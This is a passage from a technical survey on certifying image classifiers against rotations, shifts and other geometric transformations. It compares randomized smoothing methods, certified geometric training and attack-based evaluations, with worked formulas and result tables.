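Every verifier described so far carries a set of images through the network layer by layer, and its bounds loosen as the network gets deeper. None of them has certified a classifier for full-size ImageNet photographs. Randomized smoothing instead runs the network on many randomly transformed copies of an image, counts the answers and derives a certificate from the counts. It uses only the network's outputs, so it works for networks of any size or design. However, the certificate applies to the majority vote rather than to the network on its own, and it holds only with a stated confidence. It also takes thousands or even millions of network runs per image.

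### From a vote to a certified angle

Suppose for now that rotating an image by θ and then by β gives exactly the same picture as rotating it once by θ + β. The smoothed classifier rotates the image by random angles β, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and predicts the class that the network returns most often. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the network returns this class, and $p_B$ the probability that it returns the runner-up. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the prediction then stays the same for every rotation up to

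$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. The formula adapts a 2019 theorem for random pixel noise by Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter.

For example, take σ = 30 degrees and 1,000 rotated copies of a digit, of which the network labels 950 as a "3". The true $p_A$ is unknown, but a standard statistical bound puts it at 0.93 or more with 99% confidence. The runner-up then has a probability of at most 0.07. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.93)$ is 1.476 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.07)$ is −1.476, the certified radius is 15 × 2.952, or about 44 degrees. (A separate batch of copies picks the class beforehand, because using the same votes to choose the class and to bound its probability would bias the bound.)

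The proof compares two bell curves. If somebody rotates the image by θ before the vote, the total angles θ + β follow the same bell curve, now centred on θ. The network still gives the same answer at each total angle, but some angles come up more often and others less. In the worst case, all the wrong answers lie on the side towards which the curve moves. The share of votes for the correct class is then

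$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\theta/\sigma\right).$$

In the example, this guaranteed share is 68% for a 30-degree rotation and falls to 50% at 44 degrees, where the certificate ends.

The 99% confidence refers to the random draw of the votes, not to the angles. If the bound on $p_A$ is correct, the certificate covers every angle up to 44 degrees, including any that an attacker picks. An unusually lucky draw can make the bound too high, and then the certificate may be false.

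### Two interpolated rotations are not one rotation

The assumption behind this argument fails for digital images, because software interpolates each time it moves the content. Shifting the pixel row 0, 1, 0, 0 right by half a pixel gives 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0. A second half-pixel shift gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, whereas a single one-pixel shift gives 0, 0, 1, 0. The Euclidean distance between these two results (the square root of the summed squared differences) is 0.61. Interpolating twice blurs the picture, so the network classifies different images from the ones in the theorem.

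This also limits what any certificate can guarantee about an image received in use. The system may receive an image that somebody has already rotated, without the original. Proving that further rotations leave the prediction unchanged doesn't show that the original would have received the same label, since rotating the image back doesn't restore the original. Fischer and colleagues therefore distinguish between two guarantees. A distributional guarantee is a certified rate on original test images, which should carry over to new images on average. An individual guarantee covers the specific image received. They classify DeepG and other verifiers that use relaxations as giving only distributional guarantees.

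### A second vote absorbs the interpolation error

Fischer and colleagues put an upper bound E on the interpolation error, which is the distance between an image rotated twice and the same image rotated once by the summed angle. They then make the inner classifier robust to any pixel change of up to E by smoothing a second time, with random pixel noise. For each random rotation, the classifier labels thousands of noisy copies and the most common class is kept. The final prediction is the most common class across rotations. If the error exceeds E for a small share ρ of the random rotations, the formula still holds after subtracting ρ from $p_A$ and adding it to $p_B$.

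On MNIST, each image required two million network runs (200 rotations with 10,000 noisy copies each), which took 22 seconds on two GPUs. The images were also blurred and their corners blacked out to keep E small.

Three defences build on this idea. BaseSPT ignores the interpolation error, so it provides no certificate, but it made networks more accurate under attack. DistSPT estimates E in advance, either from training images or for each original test image. IndivSPT computes E for the image it receives, using interval arithmetic to enclose all the originals that could have produced it.

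IndivSPT is the only one of the three designed to give an individual guarantee without assuming that the image resembles the training data. It was tested on 1,000 MNIST images, each attacked three times. Each attack used the most harmful of 100 random rotations within ±10 degrees. The smoothed classifier was correct on 82% of the attacked images, and for 81% IndivSPT certified that the original would have received the same label. For shifts of up to one pixel in each direction, it certified 59% of the attacked versions of 100 images. Each image took 25 seconds for rotations and 34 seconds for shifts.

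DistSPT, with E estimated from training images, certified 85% of 1,000 MNIST images for rotations within ±30 degrees and 25% of 1,000 CIFAR10 images. The CIFAR10 network's clean accuracy was only 56%. On ImageNet, where clean accuracy was 38%, the certified rate was 12% with E set to 0.95, a limit that held for at least 75% of images. Raising E to 1.35, which held for at least 99% of images, halved the rate to 6%.

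The ImageNet rates also need a stronger caveat than the 99% confidence level. Computing the worst interpolation error over all angles took too long on such large images, so the team used the largest error among ten random angles. As they acknowledge, the certificates therefore formally hold only against random rotations, not against an attacker who chooses the angle. The same restriction applies to one of the main contributions they list, certifying 50% of images within ±30 degrees on Restricted ImageNet, a ten-class subset.

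### TSS covers the path with balls

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020), short for transformation-specific smoothing, removed that restriction. It sorts transformations by whether applying them repeatedly causes an interpolation error.

A transformation is resolvable if applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once with some other parameter. Gaussian blur and changes of brightness or contrast qualify, so a vote over random parameters works directly for them. Shifts by whole pixels add up exactly if whatever leaves on one side re-enters on the other. Li and colleagues instead fill the empty edge with mirrored content and still count these shifts as resolvable, though they are not strictly so. Shifting the row 1, 2, 3 one step to the right gives 1, 1, 2, and shifting it back gives 1, 2, 2, because the 3 has left the frame. The certified rates for translation, such as 50.0%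 on ImageNet for shifts of up to 100 pixels, therefore depend on how the software treats the border.

Rotation and scaling are differentially resolvable. The picture changes continuously with θ, but two applications don't combine into one. Here TSS doesn't use random rotations at all, only random pixel noise:

1. It rotates the original image to N evenly spaced angles across the range.
2. At each angle, noisy copies vote. The formula for R, with σ now the strength of the pixel noise, gives the Euclidean distance by which that picture may change without changing the prediction.
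3. It checks that the picture at every angle in between lies within the smallest of these distances from one of the N pictures.

The rotated images form a curve in the space of all images, and each vote certifies a ball around one point on it. If the balls cover the curve, the classifier is robust over the whole range of angles. With σ = 0.5 and $p_A$ at least 0.93 at every angle, each ball has a radius of at least 0.5 × 1.476, or about 0.74.

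The covering check in step 3 is deterministic. TSS measures distances at many finer angles and uses a Lipschitz constant to bound the distances at angles in between, much as DeepG does for its pixel curves. The finer angles add little computation because they require only rotating the image, not running the network. For CIFAR10 rotations, TSS used 556 main angles with 200 finer ones in each gap, and this part took less than two seconds per image. The votes take much longer because, with up to 10,000 noisy copies per main angle, one image could need 5.6 million network runs, though TSS stops sampling at an angle once the result is clear. On a single GPU, certification usually took less than 200 seconds on CIFAR10 and from 200 to 2,000 seconds on ImageNet.

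Pixel noise also makes photographs harder to recognise. The table shows how the strength of the noise affected the smoothed ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, on 500 ImageNet images with rotations within ±30 degrees.

| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55.6% | 9.8% |
| 0.50 | 46.2% | 30.4% |
| 1.00 | 32.2% | 20.0% |

The noise must be strong enough for the balls to cover the curve, but noise that is too strong makes the classifier mislabel too many images. An ordinary ResNet-50 without smoothing reached 74.4% clean accuracy on the same images, 28 percentage points more than the best setting with smoothing. TSS certified 26.4% of the ImageNet images for scaling by up to 30% in either direction.

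### DeformRS interpolates only once

*DeformRS* goes back to random parameters and avoids the interpolation error by defining the attack differently. The attacker chooses θ but does not supply a finished image. The smoothed classifier adds its own random β to θ and resamples the original once, by θ + β. The parameters add up exactly, so no second layer of noise is needed. This guarantee suits a system that controls the resampling, but it doesn't cover a file that somebody has already rotated and saved. *DeformRS* describes its results as not directly comparable with those of DeepG, DistSPT and TSS.

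For rotation and scaling, the method draws the random parameter evenly from −λ to λ instead of from a bell curve. Moving this window by θ replaces a share θ/(2λ) of the parameters in it. The top class can lose at most that share of the votes and the runner-up can gain at most as much, so the prediction is safe as long as

$$|\theta|\le\lambda\,(p_A-p_B).$$

With λ = 54 degrees and the probabilities from the earlier example, 0.93 and 0.07, the certified radius is 46 degrees. If λ is 180 degrees, the window covers the full circle, so rotating the image only reorders the angles. The vote is then the same for any θ, although it may be wrong. This automatic robustness helps explain how the method could certify at least 80% of MNIST and CIFAR10 images for rotations as large as 100 degrees.

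The next table compares certified accuracy for rotation, as a share of all test images. The DistSPT results are for the version that estimates E from training images, and those for ImageNet use the limit that held for at least 99% of images.

| Dataset and range | DistSPT | TSS | DeformRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±30° | 85% | – | 96.9% |
| MNIST, ±50° | 75% | 97.4% | – |
| CIFAR10, ±10° | 30% | 70.6% | 91.8% |
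| CIFAR10, ±30° | 25% | 63.6% | – |
| ImageNet, ±10° | 12%, random angles only | – | 39.0% |
| ImageNet, ±30° | 6%, random angles only | 30.4% | – |

DistSPT's failure probability is 1% per image, while that of TSS and *DeformRS* is 0.1%. TSS used a ResNet-110 on CIFAR10, while *DeformRS* used a ResNet-18 on MNIST and CIFAR10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. *DeformRS* used 100 copies to pick the class and 100,000 to bound its probability. Its rates are the best among several values of λ, with a separate network trained for each. Its 21-point lead over TSS on CIFAR10 is therefore weak evidence that it is the better method. *DeformRS* has no interpolation error to absorb, so it needs no pixel noise and avoids the loss of accuracy that such noise causes.

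Smoothing works well with several parameters at once. A deterministic verifier has to split the range of each parameter, so the number of cells multiplies. *DeformRS* adds noise to the six numbers that describe any affine transformation and certifies a radius in that six-dimensional space. Rotation within ±10 degrees, scaling by up to 20% and a shift of 4 pixels on MNIST or 5 on CIFAR10 together lie within a distance of 0.503 from "no change". The method certified that radius for 79.8% of MNIST images and 50.4% of CIFAR10 images. The drawback is that the certified region is a ball, which must be large enough to contain the most extreme combination.

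For free-form warps, the method adds random displacements to every pixel. It certified 90% of MNIST images and 60% of CIFAR10 images at a radius of two pixels. This radius limits the combined length of all displacements, so a single pixel may move by two pixels only if the others do not move. If the whole 28×28 image shifts by s pixels, the combined length is 28s, so the certificate covers a shift of only 0.07 pixels. The deterministic certificates for warps let every pixel move by 0.4 pixels at the same time. *DeformRS* also describes smooth warps with eight numbers, the strengths of a few slow waves across the image. These allow visible ripples, but the size of the certified warps is hard to express in pixels.

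### GSmooth replaces the transformation with a network

Some image changes have no convenient formula, or don't combine into a single change of the same kind. Examples are zoom blur, which imitates a lens zooming during the exposure, and pixelation. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a second neural network, the surrogate, to imitate such a change. It has the form

$$\tau(\theta,x)=H\big(F_1(\theta)+F_2(x)\big),$$

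where $F_1$ encodes the parameter, $F_2$ encodes the image x, and H turns the sum of the two codes into the altered image. The method adds random noise both to θ and to the sum inside the surrogate. The second noise source compensates for the part of the change that doesn't combine neatly.

The certified radius has the same form as for resolvable transformations, divided by a factor

$$M^*=\max\sqrt{1+d^2},$$

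where d measures how differently the two encoders respond to a change in the parameter. If they respond identically, d is 0 and the radius doesn't shrink. If d reaches 1.73, M* is 2 and the radius halves. The maximum runs over all parameters in the range, and it doesn't depend on the classifier.

The theorem covers the surrogate, so a certificate for the real transformation also depends on how well the surrogate approximates it. Hao and colleagues bound the effect of the approximation error and consider it negligible in practice. They report their best results for blurs and other losses of image quality. For rotation or scaling, where exact formulas exist, a learned surrogate adds a source of error that TSS doesn't have.

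### How small can the failure probability be?

Yang and colleagues call randomized smoothing unsound. One reply is that the user chooses the failure probability and can make it tiny with little loss of certified radius. In the example with 950 votes out of 1,000, reducing the failure probability from 1% to one in a billion lowers the guaranteed $p_A$ from 0.93 to just under 0.90 and the certified radius from 44 to about 38 degrees. The number of samples needed also grows slowly as the failure probability falls. To show that $p_A$ is at least 0.999, about 6,900 unanimous votes are enough for a failure probability of 0.1%, and about 20,700 for one in a billion. With a failure probability of one in a billion, the expected number of false certificates in a test set of 10,000 images is at most 0.00001.

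The objection is still correct by definition, but this source of error matters little in practice. Other sources matter more, and extra votes don't reduce them. DistSPT's ImageNet certificates depend on ten sampled angles, and GSmooth's depend on the surrogate. Software bugs are another source. Two members of the TSS team found a bug in the code of Fischer and colleagues, whose corrected rates differ from those published in 2020. A member of the *DeformRS* team found one in the first version of TSS. Rounding errors have also made some deterministic verifiers unsound.

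### The vote has to run in use

A more serious limitation is that the certificate holds for the smoothed classifier, so every prediction requires running the vote. A network with a deterministic certificate predicts in a single run. BaseSPT, the simplest of these defences, used 1,000 rotated copies per prediction and took about one second for a CIFAR10 image and five for an ImageNet image.

The theorems also describe a vote over infinitely many copies, while a real system counts a limited number. Near the edge of the certified range, the guaranteed majority can be small, such as 56% for a rotation of 40 degrees in the running example. If the true share is that low, a vote among 100 copies gives the correct class fewer than half the votes about one time in ten, even though the certificate is valid. The system can reduce this risk by using more copies or by abstaining when the vote is close.

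On small networks, accepting these drawbacks brings less benefit than it did when the smoothing methods appeared. Li and colleagues reported that DeepG certified 62.5% of CIFAR10 images for rotations within ±10 degrees and 10.6% within ±30 degrees, compared with 70.6% and 63.6% for TSS. But they gave DeepG at most 1,000 seconds per image, and a wider range needs more cells, so the time limit may partly explain the 10.6%. In 2026, Super-DeepG certified 65% of 100 CIFAR10 images within ±10 degrees in 1.9 seconds each, without noise, a vote or a failure probability. The networks and test images differ, so the 6-point difference from TSS doesn't show which approach can certify more images.

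Smoothing still has a clear advantage on large photographs. TSS certified 30.4% of 500 images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, for rotations within ±30 degrees. Super-DeepG certified only 18% of images within ±5 degrees on Tiny ImageNet, where the images are much smaller.

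## Does training for certification help?

Training can raise a network's certified accuracy by making the network more robust or by making its robustness easier to prove. An attack measures only robustness, so the share of images that withstand it can change separately from the share that can be certified.

### Equal accuracy, unequal proofs

Balunović and colleagues trained the same MNIST architecture in six ways and tested each network on shifts of up to 2 pixels in both directions. Augmentation trains on randomly shifted copies of the images. PGD training searches for the most harmful pixel noise and trains on it, while DiffAI trains on bounds for pixel noise. The attack tried 100 random shifts per image. The shares in the last three columns are out of the images that the network classified correctly, from a set of 100.

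| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack finds a failure | Certified with intervals | Certified with DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.7% | 52.0% | 0% | 12.0% |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 4.0% | 0% | 46.5% |
| PGD | 98.9% | 45.5% | 0% | 20.2% |
| DiffAI | 98.4% | 51.0% | 1.0% | 17.0% |
| PGD and augmentation | 99.1% | 1.0% | 0% | 77.0% |
| DiffAI and augmentation | 98.0% | 6.0% | 42.0% | 66.0% |

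Clean accuracy hardly varies across training methods, but DeepG's certified rate ranges from 12% to 77%. Most of the resistance to the attack comes from augmentation. Adding PGD to augmentation lowers the attack's success rate by only 3 points but raises DeepG's certified rate by 30. Unless the attack's 100 random shifts missed many failures, most of that 30-point gain comes from robustness being easier to prove, rather than from the network being more robust. The best training method also depends on the verifier. DeepG certifies the most images after PGD with augmentation, while interval analysis reaches a useful certified rate only after DiffAI with augmentation.

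Proofs can differ this much because bounds depend on how a network computes its output as well as on the output itself. Suppose a network has to pass on a value x between 0 and 1. One version passes it on directly. Another computes 100x in one neuron and 99x in a second, then subtracts the second from the first in the next layer. Both versions produce the same output for every image, so they are equally accurate and equally resistant to attacks. But interval propagation returns [0, 1] for the first version and [−99, 100] for the second.

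Linear bounds lose precision at unstable ReLUs, whose input can be either negative or positive. In *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, Han and Kim (2025) removed some of this looseness by replacing the most influential unstable ReLUs in an adversarially trained network with linear functions, which need no relaxation. They measured each ReLU's influence by multiplying the width of its input interval by the size of its outgoing weights. After the replacement, they resumed adversarial training. Certified robustness improved without certified training, but they tested only pixel noise.

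### The loss in certified geometric training

Certified geometric training (CGT) puts the verifier's bounds into the training loss. Yang and colleagues built their fast interval verifier, FGV, for this purpose.

Let f(x) be the network's scores for an image x with label y, and let ℓ be the cross-entropy loss, the usual penalty for classifiers. With two classes, ℓ is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the correct class's score minus the rival's. For a box X of pixel intervals, interval propagation gives a minimum and a maximum for every score. The worst-case scores $\hat f(X)$ combine the minimum for the correct class with the maximum for each of the others. If the range of θ has K cells with boxes $X_1,\dots,X_K$, the ideal loss is

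$$L_{\text{ideal}}=\kappa\,\ell(f(x),y)+\frac{1-\kappa}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell(\hat f(X_k),y).$$

This takes too long to compute. For CIFAR10 rotations within ±10 degrees, CGT trains on cells 0.001 degrees wide, so each image would need 20,000 propagations at every step. CGT uses one random cell instead:

1. It draws θ uniformly from the range, once for each batch of images.
2. FGV encloses the transformed images for all parameters from θ − ν to θ + ν in a box X.
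3. Interval propagation turns the box into worst-case scores.
4. The loss combines these with the scores for the image transformed by exactly θ, written $x_\theta$:

$$L=\kappa\,\ell(f(x_\theta),y)+(1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat f(X),y).$$

Suppose the correct class scores 3 on $x_\theta$ and its only rival scores 2. The first loss is log(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.31. If the intervals around these scores are [2, 4] and [1, 3], then in the worst case the correct class scores 2 and its rival scores 3, and the second loss is log(1 + e), or about 1.31. With κ = 0.5, the total loss is 0.81. The network classifies $x_\theta$ correctly, but most of its loss comes from the overlapping intervals. Training can lower this loss by moving the scores apart or narrowing the intervals.

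The weight κ sets the balance between ordinary accuracy and provable robustness. At κ = 1, the loss reduces to plain augmentation because its first term uses the transformed image rather than the original. The half-width ν sets the size of the cell that the network must handle in one proof. A larger ν widens the pixel intervals, which makes the second term stricter.

Both κ and ν change during training. On CIFAR10, Yang and colleagues trained for 30 passes through the data without any bounds, then lowered κ from 1 to 0.5 and raised ν from 0 to its final value over the next 60 passes. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) traces this weighting to a 2019 method for pixel noise, which lowered κ to 0.

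One random cell can stand in for the whole range because its expected loss is the average loss over the range. Training on random batches of images instead of the full training set relies on the same principle. The sampling is very sparse, though. CGT makes 120 passes over CIFAR10, so it trains on at most 90 of each image's 20,000 cells with the second term switched on. The network has to apply what it learns at one angle to nearby angles and to other images.

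A low average also doesn't guarantee a certificate, since one failed cell prevents it. FGV therefore still has to check every cell after training.

### Results on 10,000 images

Cohen and colleagues remeasured the CGT networks in 2026, using FGV on 10,000 test images per dataset. Their figures agree with those Yang and colleagues published. The last column gives certified accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

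| Dataset and range | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified share of correct images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 99.17% | 94.2% | 95% |
| CIFAR10, rotation ±10° | 80.47% | 63.2% | 79% |
| Tiny ImageNet, rotation ±5° | 26.01% | 13.1% | 50% |
| Tiny ImageNet, scaling ±2% | 26.12% | 15.2% | 58% |
| Tiny ImageNet, shearing ±2% | 27.28% | 18.7% | 69% |

The Tiny ImageNet network has seven layers. Yang and colleagues used a much larger one, a WideResNet, and reached 32.2% clean and 17.4% certified accuracy for the same rotations, and 35.5% clean and 25.7% certified for shearing.

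CGT also handles several transformations combined. On MNIST, with scaling and contrast changes of up to 5%, rotation of up to 5 degrees and a slight change in brightness, it achieved 92.6% certified accuracy. For the same ranges, DeepG had certified 34 of 100 images on a PGD-trained network. On CIFAR10, with rotation within ±2 degrees and shear within ±2%, CGT achieved 51.0% certified accuracy and 70.1% clean accuracy.

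Training for certification takes little compute. On one A100 GPU, a pass through CIFAR10 takes about 6 seconds, compared with 5 for augmentation alone, so the full 120 passes take about 12 minutes. GPU memory use roughly triples, from 74 to 236 megabytes.

### What the geometric bounds add

Yang and colleagues compared CGT with three other training methods, all using augmentation. One also trained on interval bounds, but for noise of equal size on every pixel. The rates below are again for FGV on the full test sets.

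| Training | MNIST shifts ±2 pixels: clean, certified | CIFAR10 rotation ±10°: clean, certified |
|---|---|---|
| CGT | 99.2%, 89.8% | 80.5%, 63.2% |
| Augmentation and interval training for pixel noise | 98.5%, 82.6% | 62.2%, 46.4% |
| Augmentation and PGD | 99.4%, 0% | 76.7%, 38.8% |
| Augmentation | 99.4%, 0% | 83.7%, 0.04% |

The zeros measure what FGV can prove and are little evidence of how robust the networks are. For the same shifts, the attack by Balunović and colleagues fooled their network trained with PGD and augmentation on only 1% of images, and DeepG certified 77%. Yang and colleagues don't report accuracy under attack for any of these networks, so we can't tell from the table whether CGT made them more robust or only easier to certify.

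The CGT paper attributes CGT's lead over ordinary interval training to bounds that follow the actual transformation. This is plausible on MNIST, where the pixel-noise method gives every pixel an interval 0.2 wide. CGT's intervals average 0.04 wide but reach 0.33 in places, so CGT allows for large changes where a shift produces them and small ones elsewhere.

On CIFAR10, the size of the perturbation region used in training may matter more than its shape. The pixel-noise method used ε = 2/255, which makes each pixel's interval about 0.016 wide. CGT's widest interval in a rotated training image averages about 0.0009, which is about 18 times narrower. A smaller ε might have recovered much of the lost accuracy, but Yang and colleagues report only one value for each dataset.

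### The advantage shrinks with a tighter verifier

CGT combined an interval verifier with matching training, and it compared well with DeepG, which was tighter but slow. Yang and colleagues concluded that training networks for certification and checking them with a fast, loose verifier was more effective. Super-DeepG has weakened this argument because it computes tight bounds quickly on networks without certified training.

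On DeepG's CIFAR10 network, trained with PGD and augmentation, Super-DeepG certified 65 of 100 images for rotations within ±10 degrees. A network trained with CGT and verified with FGV also reached 65% on the 100 images from the DeepG evaluation, but it had higher clean accuracy, 80.5% on the full test set compared with 71.2% for DeepG's network. For MNIST rotations within ±30 degrees, Super-DeepG certified 98 of 100 images on a network without certified training, while CGT with FGV certified 94.2% of 10,000 images.

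CGT networks might also score higher with Super-DeepG. Cohen and colleagues ran it on them, but chose cell sizes to match FGV's certified rate, so their comparison doesn't show how many more images Super-DeepG could certify with smaller cells.

The Tiny ImageNet results are harder to reconcile with a benefit from CGT. The verification-competition network that Cohen and colleagues tested had no geometric training, yet its clean accuracy was more than twice that of the seven-layer CGT network. Even FGV certified 35% of images for scaling and 47% for shearing on the competition network, compared with 15.2% and 18.7% on the CGT network. Sampling error on 100 images is far too small to explain this difference. The networks may differ in architecture and in other aspects of their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of CGT, but it does show that a network can reach these rates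 without certified geometric training.

FGV takes much longer to certify the competition network than the CGT network. To reach 35% for scaling, it needed cells about 29 times narrower and took about 13 seconds per image instead of 0.16. The clearest remaining reasons to use CGT are therefore fast certification and combinations of different transformations, such as scaling with rotation, which Cohen and colleagues did not test.

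### What certification costs in clean accuracy

CGT's drawbacks depend strongly on the size of its training cells. Yang and colleagues varied the training cell size and kept the certification cells fixed. The table gives training cell size as a multiple of certification cell size. The transformations are rotation within ±2 degrees with shearing within ±2% for CIFAR10, and scaling within ±2% for Tiny ImageNet.

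| CIFAR10 training cell | Clean, certified | Tiny ImageNet training cell | Clean, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 73.5%, 45.6% | 1× | 28.5%, 9.4% |
| 1.5× | 71.8%, 49.8% | 3× | 26.9%, 13.6% |
| 2× | 70.1%, 51.0% | 5× | 26.1%, 15.2% |
| 2.5× | 69.8%, 51.7% | 7× | 25.4%, 16.0% |
| 3× | 66.6%, 50.8% | 9× | 25.2%, 16.5% |

Training on cells larger than the ones to be certified helps up to a point. On CIFAR10, doubling the cell size raises certified accuracy by 5.4 points and lowers clean accuracy by 3.4 points. At three times the size, both figures fall, because the network misclassifies more images and a misclassified image cannot count as certified. The gap between clean and certified accuracy is smallest at this size, so a small gap does not by itself mean a better network.

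For CIFAR10 rotations within ±10 degrees, where the training cells are tiny, CGT's clean accuracy is just 3 points below that of augmentation alone. Training for the two other CIFAR10 ranges needed pixel intervals 15 to 33 times wider, and clean accuracy was only 70% to 71%.

Training for certification can greatly reduce clean accuracy. Balunović and colleagues certified two ResNets for rotations within ±2 degrees, and the ResNet-18 trained with DiffAI had less than half the clean accuracy of the ResNet-Tiny trained with PGD. DiffAI made interval proofs possible, but with DeepG's tight bounds, certified accuracy over all test images was about 33% for the DiffAI network and 76% for the PGD network.

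### Looser bounds can train better networks

For pixel noise, training with tighter bounds has usually produced worse networks, even though tighter bounds should estimate the worst case more accurately. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) compared bounds for training the same MNIST network, with ε = 0.3. Interval training often beat training with CROWN and DeepZ, although both give tighter bounds on normally trained networks.

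*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) attributes this to the shape of the loss. With tight bounds, the loss can jump when the weights change slightly, and it has many local minima where gradient descent gets stuck.

Such a jump can come from a single ReLU. When its input z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, DeepPoly and the usual form of CROWN choose one of two lines as the lower bound on its output, 0 if u is smaller than −l and z if u is larger. If l = −0.5 and u grows from 0.49 to 0.51, the chosen line's minimum drops from 0 to −0.5, while the interval lower bound stays at 0. The 2024 paper proposes smoothing the loss with Gaussian noise so that tight bounds become usable in training.

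*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) also cites earlier work which found that interval training produces networks whose layer-by-layer bounds stay close to the true range of outputs, while training with other bounds doesn't. This may be because an interval loss heavily penalises weights like those in the network that computes 100x − 99x, while linear bounds cancel them against each other and leave no penalty.

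CGT uses intervals because they are fast, and these results suggest that their looseness may not hurt training. Whether the paradox also holds for rotations is an open question. Yang and colleagues note that their loss could use CROWN-based bounds, but their experiments use only intervals. Super-DeepG may now be fast enough for such a test. For CIFAR10 rotations, it took about 0.0006 seconds per cell, so one cell for each of the 50,000 training images would take about 30 seconds per pass, not counting the time needed to compute gradients.

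### Newer training methods have been tested only on pixel noise

Since CGT, methods for pixel noise have changed what they combine with the interval loss. CGT adds it to the loss on a randomly transformed image. MTL-IBP, one of the leading methods in the comparison by Kaulen and colleagues, adds it to the loss on an image that an attack has altered:

$$L=\alpha\,L_{\text{interval}}+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}}.$$

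SABR, another leading method, first runs an attack to find a harmful image, then propagates a small box around that image through the network. The box doesn't cover all the allowed noise, so the training loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss. The certificates are still valid because a sound verifier checks the finished network.

Kaulen and colleagues also question comparisons that test each method at a single setting, since a method can look better simply because its developers tuned it more carefully or chose a different balance between clean and certified accuracy. They instead searched automatically over many settings for each method and kept those that no other setting beat on both measures. Many published networks were poorly tuned, and recent progress was smaller than earlier papers suggested, especially for larger noise. SABR generally did better at high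 clean accuracy and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy. The objection to single settings also applies to CGT's comparison with ordinary interval training, which uses one setting per method and dataset.

Melis and colleagues replace the attack term with distillation, in which one network learns from another. An adversarially trained teacher classifies the clean image, and the new network learns to give similar class probabilities on the attacked version. The interval loss keeps the new network easy to certify. They report state-of-the-art certified accuracy on several benchmarks. Certified accuracy was up to 5.4 points higher when the network matched the teacher's outputs rather than its internal features.

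Neither of these 2026 studies tested spatial transformations. Adapting MTL-IBP to such transformations would require only a small change to CGT. In each batch, CGT could search for the most harmful θ and use the image transformed with that θ in the first term of its loss.

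## How wide is the gap between certified and empirical accuracy?

For a single rotation, scaling or shear of a small image, certified accuracy is now within a few percentage points of empirical accuracy on several networks, and the two are equal on one MNIST network. For combinations of transformations, the gap was between 21 and 66 points in 2019, the only year with a full set of paired figures. For deterministic certificates on larger photographs, only an upper bound on the gap is known, because the papers with the best certified rates don't report results under attack.

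A weak attack widens the gap just as a weak verifier does.

### Random, gradient and grid attacks on the same networks

Engstrom and colleagues compared three attacks that rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about 10% of its size, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR10 and 24 for ImageNet:

- The random attack tries 10 random combinations of angle and shift and keeps the most harmful one.
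- The gradient attack starts from a random combination and takes 200 steps in the direction that raises the network's loss, each 1% of the parameter range.
- The grid attack tries 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts in every combination, 775 in all.

The table gives the share of test images that each network still classified correctly.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Random | Gradient | Grid |
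|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard training | 99.3% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, trained against pixel noise | 98.7% | 51.2% | 81.2% | 1.2% |
| MNIST, augmentation | 99.5% | 98.3% | 98.8% | 95.8% |
| CIFAR10, standard training | 92.6% | 20.1% | 62.7% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR10, augmentation | 90.0% | 79.9% | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet, standard training | 76.0% | 47.8% | 63.1% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet, augmentation | 66.0% | 50.6% | 66.1% | 32.9% |

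The grid search found the most failures on every network, and the gradient attack found fewer than a random search with ten guesses. On the CIFAR10 network trained with augmentation, empirical accuracy is 85.9% under the gradient attack and 58.9% under the grid search. Subtracting certified accuracy from the gradient attack figure would therefore overstate the gap by at least 27 points.

The gradient attack gets stuck at low local peaks of the loss and, on MNIST, also in large flat regions where the gradient doesn't show which way to move. This hurts pixel-noise attacks less because the peaks they reach tend to be about equally high. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* confirms that grid search finds the most failures for rotations and shifts.

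In the last row, accuracy under the gradient attack is slightly higher than clean accuracy. The attack starts from a random transformation and may never test the original image, so it can miss a failure at θ = 0. The grid includes θ = 0, so accuracy on the grid cannot exceed clean accuracy.

An attack could also succeed unfairly by pushing part of the object out of the frame. Engstrom and colleagues tested for this by adding a black border to the images, wide enough to keep all the content in view, and training new networks on the bordered images. The grid still reduced the accuracy of a standard CIFAR10 network from 91.8% to 6.6%.

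### Why a fine grid is a strong test for one or two parameters

As an image rotates, the network's scores change continuously, so the angles at which it fails form intervals. An attack that tries a grid of angles finds every failing interval wider than the grid's spacing. With 31 angles between −30 and 30 degrees, the spacing is 2 degrees, so every angle in the range is within 1 degree of a tested one. A 1-degree rotation moves the corners of an MNIST image by a third of a pixel. With 601 angles, which take only 601 runs of the network per image, the nearest tested angle is at most 0.05 degrees away, and a rotation that small moves the corners by less than a fiftieth of a pixel.

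Testing can still miss narrow intervals where the classifier fails. Engstrom and colleagues marked the harmful angles for 50 ImageNet images and found them in scattered groups rather than one block at the extremes, so testing only the largest rotations would miss many failures.

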